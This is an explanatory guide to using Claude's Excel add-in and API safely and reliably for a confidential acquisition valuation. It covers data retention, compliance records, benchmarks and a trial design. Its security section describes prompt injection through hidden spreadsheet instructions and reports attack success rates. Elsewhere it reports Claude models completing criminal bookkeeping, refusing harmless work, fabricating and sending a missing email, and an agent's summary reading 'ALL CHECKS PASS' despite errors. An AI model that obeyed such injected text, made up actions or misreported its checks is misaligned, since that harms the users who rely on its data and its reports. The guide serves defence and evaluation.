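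For each question that only direct search got right, the developer should check whether the answer was on a page that the filter had processed. Search results come back encrypted, so the developer sees only each page's title and address and has to open the page to read it. The `response_inclusion` setting should stay at its default, `"full"`, because `"excluded"` removes even the titles and addresses of filtered results and doesn't save any tokens.

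The results may well differ by type of question. If direct search is cheaper for simple lookups and filtering gives better answers to research questions, the program can use a different setting for each.

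## Protecting data and keeping a record

If the retailer hasn't yet announced that it wants to buy the smaller chain, the valuation workbook is confidential, and a leak could raise the price or end the deal. Before analysts open the workbook with Claude in Excel, the company's security team should check what a hostile file could make Claude do, where the workbook's contents go, and who can find out afterwards what happened.

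### Instructions hidden in a file

The analyst's request and the cells Claude reads enter the same context window as text. Claude has to work out which parts are instructions from the analyst and which are data, and it can get this wrong. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a cell, formula or comment, and Claude may follow it as if the analyst had written it.

When Anthropic tested the add-in, it found unusual situations in which hidden instructions could make Claude:

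- send sensitive information to an outsider through a formula, a web search or access to files
- change important data, such as financial records
- delete or corrupt data on several sheets, if the user let Claude act without checking

Outside testers also reported a data leak in November 2025, and Anthropic then added a fuller warning.

The main safeguard is a pop-up that asks the user to approve an action. In February 2026, Anthropic listed the functions that triggered it:

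| What the function can do | Functions |
|---|---|
| Fetch outside data | WEBSERVICE, STOCKHISTORY, STOCKSERIES, TRANSLATE, the CUBE functions |
| Import data from outside | IMPORTDATA, IMPORTXML, IMPORTHTML, IMPORTFEED, FILTERXML |
| Turn text into a cell reference | INDIRECT |
| Run commands | DDE |
| Run code | CALL, EVALUATE, FORMULA |
| Reach files | IMAGE, FILES, DIRECTORY, FOPEN, FWRITE, FCLOSE |
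| Read system information | REGISTER.ID, RTD, INFO |

The list was still in the help page in June. The December documentation says only that Claude asks for confirmation before a risky operation.

Some of these functions are common in legitimate workbooks. Many financial models use INDIRECT to switch between scenarios, so an analyst may see the pop-up often and start approving it without reading it. The list also doesn't cover typed numbers. If a hidden instruction made Claude lower the discount rate in the Valuation sheet from 10% to 9%, the terminal value would rise from 1,275 to 1,457 without Claude using any of the listed functions. The analyst would have to catch the change from the overwrite warning or by comparing the file with the original.

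Anthropic therefore advises people to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets. In February, it listed downloaded templates, vendor files, collaborative documents and data imports as examples of untrusted ones. That rules out many of the files used in ordinary finance work, including any workbook the target company sends. If the analyst needs figures from such a file, it's safer to copy only the numbers into a new workbook and retype the labels, which leaves behind the file's comments, formulas and text.

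Connectors increase the possible damage because they give Claude more places to send data. Even a Slack or Gmail connector that someone set up for another purpose is available in the add-in. Anthropic told Pluto Security that the standing instructions against contacting outside services are product guidance, not a security control.

Custom connectors need a separate review because Anthropic warns that they can introduce security risks. Whoever runs a connector's server receives the requests Claude sends to it, and the text the server returns could contain a prompt injection. A company should know who runs the server, what its tools can change, and whether read-only access would be enough.

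### How well Sonnet 4.6 resisted attacks

In the system card for Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported much better resistance to prompt injection than in Sonnet 4.5. In these tests, an automated attacker kept adjusting its attack to the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with Anthropic's additional safeguards turned on:

| Setting | Attempts allowed | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
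| Coding | 200 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use | 1 | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| Computer use | 200 | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.06% | 0.51% |

(In the coding and computer use tests, the models used extended thinking, which lets them reason for longer before they act.)

The browser result means that the attacker succeeded in about two of 389 scenarios. Computer use was far more vulnerable. With 200 attempts, the attacker reached 50% of its goals with the additional safeguards and 42.9% without them. All the 200-attempt percentages for computer use are multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably 14 goals and the difference is a single goal, which doesn't show that the safeguards made things worse.

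None of these tests was run in the Excel add-in. The add-in is closer to the coding test than to computer use, since Claude doesn't work through the screen. In a separate benchmark of attacks on tool use, run by the security company Gray Swan, Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6. These results are encouraging, but a company can't assume the 0% rate from coding applies to spreadsheets.

Claude may also resist an attack without mentioning it. When Anthropic reviewed the training of Sonnet 4.6, it found rare cases in which earlier versions of the model ignored a prompt injection but didn't tell the user. An analyst who gets no warning therefore can't conclude that the file contains no injection.

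Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but it kept the advice about trusted spreadsheets.

### Criminal spreadsheets on a graphical interface

The system card also reports that Sonnet 4.6 carried out some harmful requests from users themselves in Anthropic's small, simulated tests of spreadsheet work through a graphical interface. It completed simple data-management tasks that clearly belonged to criminal businesses, in areas such as human trafficking, organ theft and hacking. It would refuse these tasks without the graphical interface. It also refused some harmless work, including a request to use a company's password-protected personnel files, even though the user had supplied the password.

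Opus 4.6 had the same weakness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that the model also kept a criminal gang's accounts in a test. Anthropic said this was probably because its standard alignment training, which teaches the model how to behave, works less well in graphical settings.

This seems to conflict with a larger test of harmful computer use, which had 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Sonnet 4.6 refused more than 99% of the requests, while Opus 4.6 refused only 88%. Sonnet 4.6 may recognise an openly harmful act more easily than routine bookkeeping for a criminal business, but the spreadsheet tests were too small to confirm this.

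The finding applies to products in which Claude operates the screen, such as Claude Cowork with computer use, and is weaker evidence about the add-in. A company that allows computer use shouldn't rely on Claude's refusals to stop employees from misusing it.

Instructions should also tell Claude what to do when something is missing. Sonnet 4.6 was more likely than earlier models to work around obstacles on a graphical interface without asking. When a user asked it to forward an email that didn't exist, it occasionally made up the email and sent it. Telling it not to do this easily reduced the behaviour, so a line like "If a file, email or permission is missing, stop and ask me" is worth adding.

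### Where the data goes and how long it stays

When an analyst signs in with a Claude account, the add-in sends the conversation to Anthropic, including the cells Claude reads and any attached files. Other data stays on the analyst's computer or in the workbook:

| Data | Where it is | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and the cells Claude reads | Anthropic's servers | Up to 30 days, with some exceptions |
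| Saved conversations | The user's computer | Until someone deletes them |
| Sign-in credentials | The user's computer | Generally until the user signs out |
| The optional Claude Log sheet | The workbook | Until someone deletes the sheet |

In February, the add-in didn't save conversations between sessions. It now keeps them in browser storage on the user's computer, and the "Delete all" button removes only those copies. The October documentation was confusing because Anthropic wrote that conversations weren't stored on its servers but also gave a 30-day limit for inputs and outputs on the same page. The December version makes clear that clearing the history doesn't delete what Anthropic holds.

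A company can't shorten or lengthen the 30 days, because the add-in doesn't apply any custom retention period the company has set for Claude. This could be a problem for firms that want faster deletion and for those that have to keep records for years. Administrators can't set an expiry date for the local conversations either.

The retention rules are less clear for Pro and Max. Pluto Security notes that Anthropic promised on the add-in's help pages to delete data within 30 days, but its consumer privacy policy allows it to keep data for five years and train models on it if the user has turned on "Help improve Claude". Pluto Security found nothing that reconciled the two. An analyst shouldn't use a personal subscription for the acquisition.

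The add-in stores credentials unencrypted on the computer. Other ordinary users can't read them, but an administrator can. If the IT department exports an analyst's add-in data before replacing a laptop, the export contains these credentials and the text of the conversations, so it needs the same protection as a password file.

Sharing a workbook can also reveal the user's work with Claude. The Claude Log sheet summarises what the user asked and what Claude did. If the retailer sent its valuation to the target's advisers without removing this sheet, the advisers could read how the analyst had tested a higher price. Once a user turns the log on, it applies to every workbook they open in that browser profile. Even without the log, the add-in leaves a random identifier and a display setting in the file. These contain no conversation text, but they show that someone used Claude with the workbook.

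### Who can check what happened

The 30-day copy on Anthropic's servers isn't an audit trail the company can search. For that, Enterprise customers have audit logs, which list activity in the company's Claude account, and the Compliance API, through which the company's own software can retrieve records. The add-in's coverage changed during 2026:

| Control | February | June | October | December |
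|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise audit logs | No | No | No | No |
| Compliance API | No | No | Public beta | Yes |
| Custom retention settings | No | No | No | No |

By December, Anthropic had dropped the beta label from the Compliance API coverage. Enterprise companies that already use the API don't need extra setup.

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists what such a record contains for those two products: prompts, responses, tool calls, the user's verified email address and timestamps. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that transcripts of local sessions "in apps such as Cowork and Claude Code" stay in the Compliance API for six years by default. A company should ask whether the same rule applies to Excel sessions, because six years is much longer than 30 days.

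Pluto Security criticised gaps in the add-ins' audit records after their general release in May. The traffic goes straight to Anthropic, so Microsoft's audit logs and Purview compliance tools don't record it. At the time, Anthropic's audit logs and Compliance API didn't either, so a confidential document could leave the company without appearing in any of these systems. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. Pluto Security accepted this but argued that ordinary office workers don't understand the consequences. Both positions are reasonable, since Anthropic had disclosed the gaps in its help pages, but an analyst who sees only the side panel has no reason to look there. The Compliance API has since closed the most important gap, but only for Enterprise customers.

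Enterprise customers can also keep their own record. In June, Anthropic described how to send the add-in's activity to a collector, a program that gathers logs, using the open standard OpenTelemetry. The collector receives prompts, document references, and the inputs and outputs of Claude's tools. By default, it doesn't receive the text of Claude's chat replies, according to Anthropic. If the analyst asks whether the target is overpriced, the record will show the question and the cells Claude read, but not the answer. It will also show a formula Claude wrote into a cell, because that is a tool input, although a size limit may cut off long formulas.

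The collector has to accept data directly from each user's browser, which hosted services such as Grafana Cloud generally don't do, so Anthropic recommends running a collector in-house and forwarding the data from there. The collector will hold confidential prompts and figures, so few people should have access to it.

Keeping the most sensitive files away from Claude is safer still. Enterprise administrators can block chosen Microsoft Purview sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential". Anthropic says Claude then won't work with a workbook that has a blocked label or one whose label it can't read. This protects only correctly labelled files.

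### Zero data retention and HIPAA in the API

Developers who use the API can ask Anthropic's sales team for zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after the API has returned the answer. Claude for Excel isn't eligible for it.

Zero data retention doesn't cover every API feature. Dynamic filtering runs code in a container, and Anthropic can keep the container's data for up to 30 days. A developer who needs zero data retention has to turn filtering off by setting `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]`.

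The same applies to HIPAA, the American law that protects health information. A company that handles such data through the API needs a signed agreement with Anthropic and may use only eligible features:

| API feature | Zero data retention | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, called directly | Yes | Yes |
| Web fetch, called directly | Yes | No |
| Dynamic filtering | No | No |
| Code execution | No | No |
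| Programmatic tool calling | No | No |
| MCP connector | No | No |
| Tool search | Yes | No |
| Memory | Yes | Yes |

Memory qualifies for both because the developer's own program stores the notes. The Monday comparison could keep using memory under zero data retention, but would have to collect the stores' sales with ordinary tool calls.

Mistakes are easier to miss under zero data retention than under HIPAA. If a request includes dynamic filtering, the API rejects it with an error for a HIPAA organisation, but under zero data retention the request normally succeeds and the data isn't covered by the arrangement. A developer who upgrades from the 2025 search tool to a newer version and forgets to set `allowed_callers` therefore won't see an error. An automated test that checks this field before each release would catch the mistake.

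Even when a request is correct, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag the conversation. The data retention arrangement also doesn't cover other companies, so a website may log the address of a page that Claude fetches. Some newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require 30 days of retention unless the customer has special permission or uses a newer arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Sonnet 4.6 doesn't have this requirement.

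### A checklist for confidential work

1. **Choose the plan.** Use Enterprise if the company needs Compliance API records or wants to block sensitivity labels.
2. **Settle retention.** Confirm that the 30-day limit is acceptable, and ask Anthropic how long the Compliance API keeps Excel sessions.
3. **Test the record.** Have someone edit a dummy workbook, then check that the company can find the user, the prompt and the changed cell.
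4. **Block labels.** Try to open a dummy file with a blocked label before trusting the setting.
5. **Limit connections.** Turn off connectors the task doesn't need and review every custom one. Team and Enterprise owners can also turn off "Let Claude work across apps", which Anthropic lists under the organisation's Office agents settings.
6. **Check API requests.** For zero data retention or HIPAA, set web search to direct calls and remove ineligible tools.
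7. **Check each file's origin.** Copy only the numbers from outside files into a clean workbook, and keep an untouched original of any workbook Claude will edit.
8. **Read every confirmation.** Refuse any action that the task doesn't require, and stop working with the file until someone has inspected it.
9. **Clean the file before sending it.** Compare it with the original and delete the Claude Log sheet.
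10. **Clear the computer before someone else gets it.** Delete the saved conversations, sign out of the add-in in each Office app, and wipe the user's profile.

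## Testing whether the work is good enough

A company can protect a workbook well and still get the wrong price for the smaller chain. Anthropic published several scores for Sonnet 4.6 on office work when it released the model, and outside researchers have since tested newer models and the Excel add-in. None of these tests used the add-in with live data connectors, so a company that wants to rely on the two together has to run its own trial.

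### The launch scores

Three of the benchmarks in the system card come closest to an analyst's work:

| | OSWorld-Verified | GDPval-AA | Finance Agent v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Operate ordinary software on a simulated computer | Produce documents, slides and spreadsheets | Answer questions from listed companies' SEC filings |
| Score | Tasks completed at the first attempt | Rating from blind comparisons of two outputs | Accuracy of the answers |
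| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 1633 | 63.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | 1606 | 60.05% |

OSWorld-Verified tests computer use on a simulated Linux machine, in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Anthropic allowed up to 100 actions per task and averaged five runs. Sonnet 4.6 did much better than Sonnet 4.5, which scored 61.4%, but still failed more than a quarter of the time. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 differed by one task in 500. The benchmark leaves out Excel, which doesn't run on Linux, and the Excel add-in doesn't work through the screen anyway. The average doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.6 failed the same tasks in every run, which matters a lot to someone deciding which jobs to give it.

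GDPval-AA uses 220 tasks that OpenAI published from a larger set of 1,320, covering 44 occupations. In OpenAI's original test, *GDPval*, experts say which of two outputs they prefer, but Artificial Analysis replaced the experts with an AI model for GDPval-AA. In early 2026 the only judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

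The results are Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of d points wins this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Sonnet 4.6's lead of 27 points over Opus 4.6 means it would win about 54% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Its lead of 357 points over Sonnet 4.5 means about 89%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 matches flagship AI performance at one-fifth the cost* made a lot of the first gap. (The headline is also wrong about the price, since Sonnet 4.6 cost three fifths as much per token as Opus 4.6.)

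A workbook can win a preference comparison and still be wrong, for example when both models get the terminal value wrong. The February ratings also can't be compared with today's, because the current version uses a panel of judges and a different scale, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Finance Agent is the most relevant of the three to the retailer, though it tests research rather than spreadsheet work. Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.3% with maximum thinking and 61.4% with the next setting down. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, models did best at simple retrieval, which analysts find easy but time-consuming. Small gaps between models shouldn't decide anything here either, since Anthropic reported 60.7% for Opus 4.6 in its February post on finance and 60.05% in the system card two weeks later.

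Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* is much harder than its predecessor. An answer gets no credit if it misses any fact the graders consider essential. In June 2026 the best model scored 57.86% with partial credit, and the strongest models answered about 46% of questions perfectly. No model scored above 23% on the financial modelling questions.

Anthropic also ran an internal test called Real-World Finance, which has about 50 tasks, roughly 80% of them spreadsheets. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.5 but lower than Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that no third party has validated the test and that it covers only a single pass, whereas most analysts go back and forth with the model.

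MCP-Atlas, in which a model has to find the right tools on several MCP servers and combine their results, is the closest thing to a test of connectors. Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3%, a large improvement on Sonnet 4.5's 43.8%. But the benchmark doesn't involve Excel, and a model with that score could still often produce wrong figures.

### Customers' figures

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that early customers needed fewer rounds of revision and that financial analysis stood out. Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, reported that Sonnet 4.6 scored 15 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 on questions that required heavy reasoning. Pace, which automates insurance work, reported that Sonnet 4.6 scored 94% on its own insurance benchmark.

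Both companies probably reported their results honestly, but Anthropic chose which customers to quote. Suppose 20 customers each test a new model, the true gain is 5 points for all of them, and chance typically moves each result by 5 points. On average, the best of the 20 results will show a gain of about 14 points. A reader who sees only that result will think the model improved almost three times as much as it did.

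The size of the test matters too. If Pace's benchmark had 50 tasks, 94% would mean 47 successes, and the true success rate could plausibly be from 84% to 98%. A high score on insurance forms is also weak evidence that the model can value a company. These figures give a similar company good reason to try the model, but it would still need to run its own trial before relying on it.

### Independent tests of financial models

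Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* tests the kind of work the retailer's analyst does. The agent gets a business scenario and source files, and must produce a complete financial model that would take an expert at least five hours. In half of the test, the agent fills in a template, and Vals AI compares the cells with a correct version. In the other half, it builds the workbook from scratch and gets partial credit for numbers, formulas and presentation.

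| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 60.2% | 75.7% |
| Filling in a template | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Building from nothing | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| Valuations from future cash flows | 38% | 70% |
| Summaries of a company's data | 78% | 86% |
| Number checks (building from nothing) | 58% | 65% |
| Formula checks (building from nothing) | 82% | 90% |

The last two rows are the most useful for reviewers. A formula that refers to the right cells still gives the wrong result if one of those cells is wrong, so an analyst who only checks that the formulas look sensible will miss many of the errors.

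Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in October 2026 with 76.7%. Sonnet 4.6 is no longer good value for this work, because it cost $7.23 per task, while OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scored 68.5% for 14 cents. Newer models also lead on Vals AI's *Vals Index*, which combines finance, coding, legal and tax work. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first there on 21 November with 70.06%, just ahead of Sonnet 5.5.

The agents in Vals AI's spreadsheet test wrote their workbooks with command-line tools, not the add-in. Two academic benchmarks tested the add-in itself. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from modelling competitions and a training course. The add-in got nearly everything right on tasks up to medium difficulty. On the hardest tasks it often left parts of the workbook unfinished, and in one case it typed in the numbers for an entire model instead of writing formulas. Its workbooks were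 also worse than those from the ordinary Claude web app, which surprised the researchers because Anthropic had built the add-in for spreadsheets.

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder follow-up, MBABench-2.0. It has 101 new tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. To pass, a workbook has to answer every question correctly and break only a few of up to 126 rules, such as those on clear units and flexible dates. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

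The agents are better at arithmetic than that number suggests. Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly on one very difficult task and still failed, partly because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon in the model. Judged only on correct answers, the top agent passed 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder and 45% of the hard ones. Those rates are still too low to use the results without checking them.

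Poeltl and colleagues ran the add-in with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The add-in gave about as many correct answers as Claude Cowork did with the same models, but it explained fewer formulas and was less careful with formatting. Each agent tried each task only once, and the inputs were in the files, so the add-in never had to fetch a figure through a connector. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the research, but its findings were still quite unflattering to their products.

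Finance professionals have also run hands-on tests, but the published rankings need careful reading. The training company Wall Street Prep gave several agents a realistic modelling task and had analysts judge the results. The software company Primer then repeated the exercise, adding its own product and replacing the analysts with AI judges. Primer's *Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling* (2026) ranked Primer first.

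### Typical errors

Poeltl and colleagues looked at every attempt with a wrong final answer and sorted the causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Compared a profit that included other income with a budget that excluded it |
| Unfinished or broken file | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
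| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Included 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for implausible results | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

For the Claude and GPT agents, the first two causes made up 85% of the failures. An analyst should therefore check whether Claude understood the task before looking at individual formulas.

The workbook's own checks can't replace this review. Agents often add a summary cell that shows "OK" if none of the checks says "FAIL". Excel's COUNTIF function doesn't count a cell with an error such as #VALUE! as a "FAIL", so the summary can show "OK" when a check is broken. With Opus 5, the add-in produced a summary that read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculation contained #NAME? errors. If the checks are in D7:D30, with one in every row, this formula is safer:

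`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"OK")=ROWS(D7:D30),"OK","FAIL")`

It requires every check to show "OK", so a broken check counts as a failure. A check that compares the model only with itself can still pass when the valuation is absurd.

A correct number can also come from a faulty calculation. Yen and colleagues describe a case where the Claude web app, adding up four quarters of earnings, shifted the range by one quarter. The quarters were so similar that the final answer still matched. With less even figures, it would have been wrong.

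### Running a trial

A trial on the company's own files can cover what the benchmarks leave out, including connectors and the way its analysts write requests. It could go like this:

1. Choose 12 finished workbooks, some easy and some hard. Have two people confirm the correct answers separately. Private files are best, because a model may have seen public examples in training. Remove the results and keep the inputs.
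2. Include at least three tasks that need a connector. Record the right value, period, definition and company for each figure, so that a correct number for the wrong year counts as an error.
3. Write the requests as an analyst would. If two colleagues understand a request differently, fix the request or accept both answers.
4. Prepare a second set of answers with a few inputs changed. When Claude has finished, change those inputs and compare again. This catches typed-in results and ranges that were right only by luck.
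5. Plant errors in copies of some workbooks and ask Claude to find them. IB-bench, a set of junior analysts' tasks, includes broken models of this kind. Good candidates are wrong signs and the silent mistakes that Anthropic's audit skill looks for. Include clean copies too, since a tool that flags everything will also find every planted error.
6. Run each task five times, each with a fresh copy of the file and a new conversation. Write down the date and the model, because the add-in doesn't show a version number that would identify later changes.
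7. Count the runs with any error, the wrong cells, and the separate mistakes that caused them.
8. Time the prompting, checking and fixing. The reviewer shouldn't have the answers. Have analysts do some of the tasks without Claude as well, because people also make mistakes and the benchmarks don't show how many.

Suppose the company plants 20 errors, and Claude finds 15 of them but also flags 10 correct cells. It has found 75% of the errors, and 40% of its warnings are false. Whether that is useful depends mostly on how long it takes to dismiss a false warning.

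Repeating the tasks shows how reliable Claude is. If Claude gets a task right 80% of the time and the runs are independent, it will get five in a row right only 33% of the time. But five matching answers don't prove that the answer is right. In the difficult task with 130 questions, seven different agents misread the same question and reported a balance of $933.6 million instead of a cash movement of $26.4 million. A second run, or even a second model, might have made the same mistake.

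### From wrong cells to wrong workbooks

Even a 1% error rate per cell can leave most workbooks with at least one mistake. Suppose Claude edits 200 cells in a workbook, each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole workbook is right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. For 90% of such workbooks to be flawless, Claude could get at most about one cell in 1,900 wrong.

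Real errors aren't independent. A wrong discount rate affects every value that depends on it, and a faulty formula copied across a row is wrong in every column. In the 130-question task, the financial model covers 3,653 days, and a mistake in the first day's cash carries over to every later day. But a wrong final ratio may affect only one cell.

Suppose each separate mistake makes k cells wrong on average, counting the first. With the same 1% of wrong cells, the chance of a flawless workbook is roughly (1 − 0.01/k)^200:

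| Wrong cells per mistake (k) | Flawless workbooks | Wrong cells in a typical flawed workbook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2 |
| 5 | 67% | 6 |
| 20 | 90% | 21 |

As errors cluster more, more workbooks are flawless, but each flawed one tends to contain more errors. The benchmarks don't give a value for k, so the company has to measure it.

In the trial, 12 workbooks with five runs each give 60 runs and 12,000 edited cells. If 120 cells, or 1%, are wrong and the reviewers trace them to 24 mistakes in 18 runs, then each mistake made five cells wrong on average. The other 42 runs, or 70%, would have no errors, which is close to the 67% in the table and far from 13%.

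The 60 runs are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover only 12 workbooks. If all 18 flawed runs came from five of the workbooks, Claude handled the other seven reliably. With so few workbooks, the true share of such work that it can handle reliably could be anywhere from about 32% to 81%. Testing new workbooks would narrow that range, but more runs of the same ones wouldn't help much. It's also worth checking whether the five difficult workbooks have something in common, such as debt schedules, that the company could keep away from Claude.

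The last thing to measure is how many mistakes the reviewers catch. Suppose they find 18 of the 24, and the other six remain in five of the 60 workbooks. Analysts working without Claude have the same error rate, leaving mistakes in one in 12 workbooks, and take 180 minutes per workbook. With Claude, each workbook takes an average of 110 minutes, with 15 spent prompting, 70 checking and 25 fixing. The company therefore saves 70 minutes per workbook at the same error rate. Skipping the checking and fixing would save 165 minutes, but 18 of the 60 workbooks would go out with errors instead of five.

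## Fitting the features to work in companies

If the trial goes well, the retailer may want to give Claude to all its analysts. It then has to choose a plan, install the add-in on their computers, and decide whether Microsoft's or OpenAI's assistant would be a better buy.

### Finance first

In the launch post for Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic advertised the model for "economically valuable office tasks". All six data providers it named sell financial data, though it didn't say the Excel add-in was for financial analysts. The add-in began in October 2025 as part of a package for the financial sector, alongside skills for cash flow models and valuation comparisons, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic activates Claude's Excel integration for all Pro subscribers*.

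The sample prompts in Anthropic's documentation are written for people with some training in finance. One is "Populate this LBO template with a $500M purchase price and 6x leverage." In an LBO, or leveraged buyout, the buyer pays for a company largely with borrowed money, and 6x leverage normally means debt of six times EBITDA. If EBITDA is $50 million, the buyer borrows $300 million and puts in $200 million of its own.

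The launch post doesn't explain why finance came first. A likely reason is that analysts already work in Excel and their employers often already pay for the data, so Anthropic could sell Claude to those employers without asking them to replace either. Analysts' time is also expensive, so saving a little of it can cover a subscription.

The API tools are for companies that want to build their own agents, in finance or elsewhere. Anthropic listed them next to the Excel connectors without presenting the two as one package, but they overlap. The add-in uses programmatic tool calling, and developers can connect to the same kind of MCP server that analysts use in Excel. For software without such an interface, Anthropic offered computer use in the launch post. Anthropic appears to be planning to reach office work through whatever route a company's software allows, though this is an inference.

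By November, Anthropic's stated aim extended well beyond finance. Its *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) says Claude Code changed how developers work and adds, "Our goal is to bring that magic to every team".

### Choosing a plan and installing the add-in

All four paid plans include the add-in and connectors, so the choice depends mostly on how much control the company needs.

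| Plan | What the buyer gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Free | File creation and connectors in the Claude app | The Excel add-in |
| Pro or Max | The add-in and connectors for one person | Company-wide controls |
| Team | Owners can manage connectors and work across Office apps | Compliance API records and detailed roles |
| Enterprise | Compliance API records, and roles that limit connectors and models | Audit logs of work in the add-in |

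Since May, Enterprise administrators have been able to choose which connectors, and which tools within them, each role can use, according to Anthropic's release notes. The retailer could give its treasury team LSEG's bond tools and its store analysts only Daloopa.

Enterprise administrators can also limit which models people use, with a control that entered beta in July. This is useful after a trial, because the results apply only to the model the company tested. Testing a second model is also worthwhile, because the first may become unavailable. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, for example, and didn't start restoring it until 1 July.

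Small companies no longer have to negotiate for these controls, because Anthropic began selling Enterprise plans on its website on 12 February, five days before it released Sonnet 4.6.

One analyst can install the add-in in a few minutes, which is enough for a trial with dummy files. Central installation takes longer, but it lets the company assign the add-in to chosen groups. It can fail if the company uses Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft service that many security teams use to give administrators their powers only when they need them. Microsoft's installation page doesn't recognise those temporary powers, so Anthropic recommends using an account with a permanent administrator role. Security teams use the service to avoid such accounts, so the company should limit who can use this one.

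### A Claude account or a cloud platform

Since March 2026, companies that buy Claude models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft have been able to run the add-in without Claude accounts. The add-in connects either directly to the cloud platform or through the company's own gateway, a server that passes requests to a model provider.

| | Claude account | Cloud platform or gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the prompts | Anthropic | The provider the company chooses |
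| Connectors | Users can choose from a directory | Only the servers an administrator sets up |
| Dictation | Yes | No |
| Setting up | Install and sign in | IT staff configure access, permissions and the network |
| Paying | Claude subscription | Normally the cloud provider's bill, by the token |

The cloud route suits a bank that has already approved Amazon for confidential data. A Claude account is simpler for a retailer that mainly wants the financial connectors.

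Some data still goes to companies other than the provider the company chooses. Anthropic's server supplies the add-in's interface and receives operational data, but not prompts or responses. Queries from the built-in web search go to Anthropic's search provider. If an analyst asks Claude to look up recent news about the takeover target, the query could reveal the target's name to a company the bank hasn't approved. An administrator can turn off the built-in search with the `disabled_features` setting and connect a search tool inside the company's network.

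The same setting can require Claude to ask before editing. Adding `permission_mode.accept_all_edits` to the list keeps everyone in "Ask before edits", which would be a sensible default for a team's first few months.

Anthropic provides a setup wizard, but the IT team still has to manage its own cloud account and credentials. It also needs to check older installations, because some companies put access tokens in the part of the add-in's web address that servers record in their logs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the add-in ignores tokens there from 19 October 2026, so installations that still keep them there may fail to connect.

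### Using the add-in or building on the API

The add-in is best when an analyst wants to try something, look at the result and change it. The API is better for repeated jobs, because nobody has to open Excel and type the request. But a developer has to build and maintain the program, and no analyst sees each edit as it happens.

The Monday comparison gives a rough idea of when using the API saves time overall. If the comparison takes 30 minutes with the add-in and checking an automatic version takes five, a program saves 25 minutes a week, or about 22 hours a year. If the program takes 40 hours to build and ten hours a year to maintain, it takes about 3.4 years to save as much time as was spent on it. With ten competitors and the same saving on each, it saves about 217 hours a year and reaches that point in about ten weeks.

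These figures count a developer's hour the same as an analyst's and leave out the tokens. They also hold only if the same program can handle all ten competitors, which it may not if the companies report their results differently. It's usually best to start with the add-in, because after a few weeks of real requests the company will know which ones repeat often enough to automate.

### What Anthropic built on the February release

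Later products reused the February features, especially the connectors:

| Date in 2026 | New product | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Finance plugins for Claude Cowork | Connections to financial data |
| 11 March | Shared conversations in Excel and PowerPoint | The Excel add-in and its connectors |
| May | General release of the Excel, PowerPoint and Word add-ins | The beta add-ins |
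| May | Ten agents for financial services | Connectors, skills and the Office add-ins |
| 10 November | Claude Sheets | Connectors and Claude's ability to create spreadsheets |

The Decoder's *Claude can now jump between Excel and PowerPoint on its own* covers the February news, including plugins from S&P Global and LSEG and new interfaces to FactSet and MSCI, which calculates stock market indexes. A plugin packages instructions and connections for a kind of work. But according to Anthropic's release notes, the add-ins themselves changed on 11 March, when Claude became able to carry one conversation from the Excel panel to the PowerPoint panel.

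Claude's ability to work across Excel, PowerPoint and Word helps when the retailer's analyst has to present the valuation. If the analyst raises the long-term growth rate from 2% to 3%, the terminal value in the workbook rises from 1,275 to 1,471. Anthropic advertises that the chart in PowerPoint and the number in a Word memo then update too. But Claude works only across open files, so a board presentation that was closed at the time would still show 1,275. The analyst should search the finished documents for the old number before sending them.

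Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* introduced the ten agents in May. Each is a template combining skills, connectors, and additional Claude models that handle smaller tasks for the main agent. One builds pitchbooks, the presentations bankers use to propose deals. Others check valuations, reconcile accounts or help close the books at the end of the month.

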